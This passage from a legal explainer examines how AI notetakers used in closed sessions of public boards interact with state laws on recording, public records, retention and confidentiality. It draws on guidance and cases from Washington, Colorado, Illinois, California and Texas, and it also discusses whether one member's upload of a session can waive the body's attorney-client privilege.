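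In Washington, an agency that can record a meeting is not automatically required to do so, according to Washington State Archives' *Do Agency Meetings Need to Be Recorded?* (2024). A bill described in Washington State House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis HB 1210* would require school boards to make audio recordings of their meetings and keep them for five years, except for executive sessions, the usual statutory name for closed sessions.

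In states that require closed sessions to be recorded, an AI summary is unlikely to satisfy the law. Illinois requires an audio or video recording, and Colorado requires the body to record the discussion electronically, whereas a summary is software's account of the discussion. Even a full transcript leaves out tone and may attribute remarks to the wrong speaker. A Colorado or Illinois board that uses an AI notetaker will therefore probably have two records of the same session, which may differ.

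### Is the AI file a public record?

In Washington, an AI summary of a closed session is almost certainly a public record. Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) counts any input or output that relates to public business as a public record. MRSC, in an answer reviewed in October 2025, says it is generally accepted that AI chat histories and meeting summaries are public records. Neither source makes an exception for closed sessions.

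An agency must keep a public record for a set time, search for it when someone asks, and either produce it or name an exemption, so the public may not be able to read every public record. Washington Public Ports Association's *Public Meeting Records in Age of AI* (2026), a set of training slides, warns officials to judge each request and record individually, since the answer often depends on the content of the prompt and the chatbot conversation. A Washington board that transcribes a closed session can claim privilege for its lawyer's advice, but for the rest it has to find an exemption that fits what members said.

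A board that records a closed session is in a harder position if its state doesn't expect such records to exist. Under California law, the minute book of a closed session is not a public record, and Illinois and Texas similarly restrict access to their recordings. Washington requires no record of a closed session, so only the general exemptions can protect a transcript made there.

Other states offer less guidance or a different answer. In Massachusetts, Woodland and colleagues found that the attorney general's office had issued only one decision that touched on AI, and only tangentially. There was no clear guidance on whether AI-generated minutes satisfy the law, or how closely a person must review them before a board approves them. The town of Belchertown nonetheless already uses AI to transcribe meetings for its minutes.

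*"Preliminary" by Policy?* (Brummett, 2026) discusses a recent opinion by Kentucky's attorney general and concludes that a carefully written AI policy may allow an agency to shield its use of AI from the public. Such a rule fits poorly with the purpose of a public-records law, because the agency that wants secrecy also writes the test for it. A board that wants its AI notes to count as preliminary drafts should at least treat them as drafts, by correcting them into minutes and not relying on them afterwards.

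### How long to keep it

Washington has no retention schedule written for AI. MRSC suggests three existing categories, depending on what the file was for:

- For a formal staff or committee meeting, the agency keeps recordings and transcripts for two years after the end of the calendar year.
- If people were only exchanging ideas, it can destroy the file once it no longer needs it.
- If the summary was raw material for a more formal document, such as minutes, it must keep the summary until that document is finished.

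None of these categories neatly fits a governing body's closed session, and MRSC refers agencies to the State Archivist for rulings on particular uses. The third comes closest to how a clerk would use a notetaker, but it covers cases where someone writes formal minutes, which Washington does not require for a closed session.

Statutes that require recording usually also set how long the recording must be kept. Colorado requires local bodies to keep it for at least 90 days and Texas for two years. Illinois allows a body to destroy it after 18 months, but only if the body has approved both the destruction and written minutes of the meeting. UMass Lowell's 60-day default for AI-generated content would be too short in all three states, so a board that used a notetaker's audio as its official recording would break the law if it kept that default.

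Quick deletion offers less protection than it seems to, because a body must produce whatever records exist on the date of the request. The Aurora reporter made the request after four days.

UMass Lowell tells staff to turn AI tools on only when they have a clear need, and not to leave them on by default, because the tools generate records. In MRSC's *PRA 2025*, the legal consultant Sarah Doar describes joining a two-person Teams meeting in late 2025 and finding that an AI "Facilitator" was transcribing it. She turned it off at once, but it still sent both people a link to a transcript of the first few minutes and a summary, creating a public record that neither had decided to create. The meeting was not a closed session, but the software would have done the same in one.

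### The provider's copy

A transcript stored on a company's servers may still be a government record. The UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* makes this argument for North Carolina. If an official made or received the record and has the legal right to retrieve it at any time, it arguably remains the government's, whoever stores it. Otherwise, any official email on an outside company's server would also escape the records law. In November 2026, a Colorado judge reached a similar result about police records. Roberts (2026), in *Judge: Boulder PD’s Flock contract does not ‘eliminate its obligations’ under CCJRA*, reports that the Boulder police must still search for licence-plate images requested under the state's criminal-records act, despite their contract with Flock, the camera company.

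The argument from control also helps the board keep its session confidential. If the university can retrieve and delete the transcript whenever it likes, and the provider may do nothing with it except store it, the provider is holding the record on the board's behalf, and it is hard to say that anyone has disclosed the session. But if the university tells a reporter that the transcript belongs to the provider and is outside the university's control, it has more or less admitted that an outsider has a record of its closed session.

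Copies that the university can't retrieve, such as logs a provider keeps for its own purposes, are more troublesome. They are probably not the university's public records under the North Carolina test, but they are the best evidence that somebody else now has the information.

California's Brown Act raises the issue most directly. Section 54963 of the Government Code forbids anyone to disclose confidential information "acquired by being present in a closed session" to a person not entitled to receive it, unless the body authorises the disclosure. Information is confidential if it was communicated in the session and relates specifically to the lawful ground for closing it. A court can issue an injunction against disclosure. The body can discipline an employee who wilfully discloses confidential information, and refer a member who does so to a grand jury.

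A board that approves a notetaker under a strict contract has authorised any disclosure that results. A member who starts one on her own phone has no such authority, and the provider of a consumer app does not seem to be a person entitled to hear about settlement figures. Discipline and referral require a wilful disclosure, so she might escape both if she thought the app merely took notes, but the board could still ask a court to stop the information spreading further. The wording may not cover an assistant in the board office who was outside the room and pasted in notes that someone gave her later.

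The section allows people who think a session was illegal to complain in confidence to a prosecutor or grand jury, and to publicly criticise what the body did, including the nature and extent of illegal action. Uploading the entire discussion to a chatbot to ask whether it was lawful is harder to fit within those exceptions.

Texas is harsher and makes it a crime to knowingly disclose the official recording or certified agenda of a lawfully closed meeting to a member of the public without lawful authority. The statute covers the official record, not a member's private one. It would therefore apply more readily to a clerk who ran the recording through a public transcription website than to a member who made his own record with an app, assuming the website's owner counts as a member of the public.

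Official guidance on choosing a tool deals mainly with security. The Maryland Department of Information Technology's *AI Governance Card* steers state agencies towards transcription by Gemini and Copilot because both have a high-level federal security authorisation. It also notes that many consumer transcription services do not meet the rules for health information by default. These are reasonable minimum requirements, but a security authorisation does not settle whether the provider is "entitled to receive" a closed session. The contract and the body's vote to use the tool matter more to that question.

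### Can one member's upload waive the body's privilege?

Aurora's lawyers told the appeals court that two council members could not waive the city's privilege, because only a majority could. The council had acted on that basis when the newspaper wanted a judge to hear the recording, voting to authorise a waiver for that purpose alone.

Neither appeals court ruled on the argument that a single member cannot waive a public body's privilege, because the newspaper's case depended on a letter the city had published. The argument is consistent with the U.S. Supreme Court's view that a company's privilege is controlled by the people with power to act for the company. It should normally defeat a claim that one member waived privilege by running an AI notetaker. Colorado's highest court also requires the requester to prove the waiver.

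He may find the evidence through the body's own search for records, at least in Washington. Courts there require council members and staff to search their own files, devices and accounts for requested records and hand them to the agency, which decides what is exempt. The member usually signs an affidavit describing the search. If a member refuses, the agency has done its duty by asking in good faith, according to MRSC, but anyone who knowingly conceals public records can face criminal penalties. A trustee with a transcript in a personal account may therefore have to admit in writing to having it.

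She might reply that the file was only her own notes. Washington State Archives' *How Long Do Individual Meeting Members' Notes/Recordings Need to Be Kept?* (2021) allows members to destroy notes and recordings they made for their own use once they no longer need them. But that advice predates the common use of AI notetakers, and a summary that an app emails to everyone on the invitation was not made for one person's use. MRSC tests such files by asking who caused the record to be created, for what purpose, and who has access to it. She also shouldn't delete the file after a request arrives.

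The university's argument is much weaker if the trustees went along with the notetaker. Suppose the chair starts a consumer notetaking app at the beginning of a closed session on the contractor's claim, and the trustees see the notice on their screens and keep talking to their lawyer. The board has not voted to waive the privilege, but a majority has knowingly let the provider listen, so the contractor could argue that the people with power to waive it had done so.
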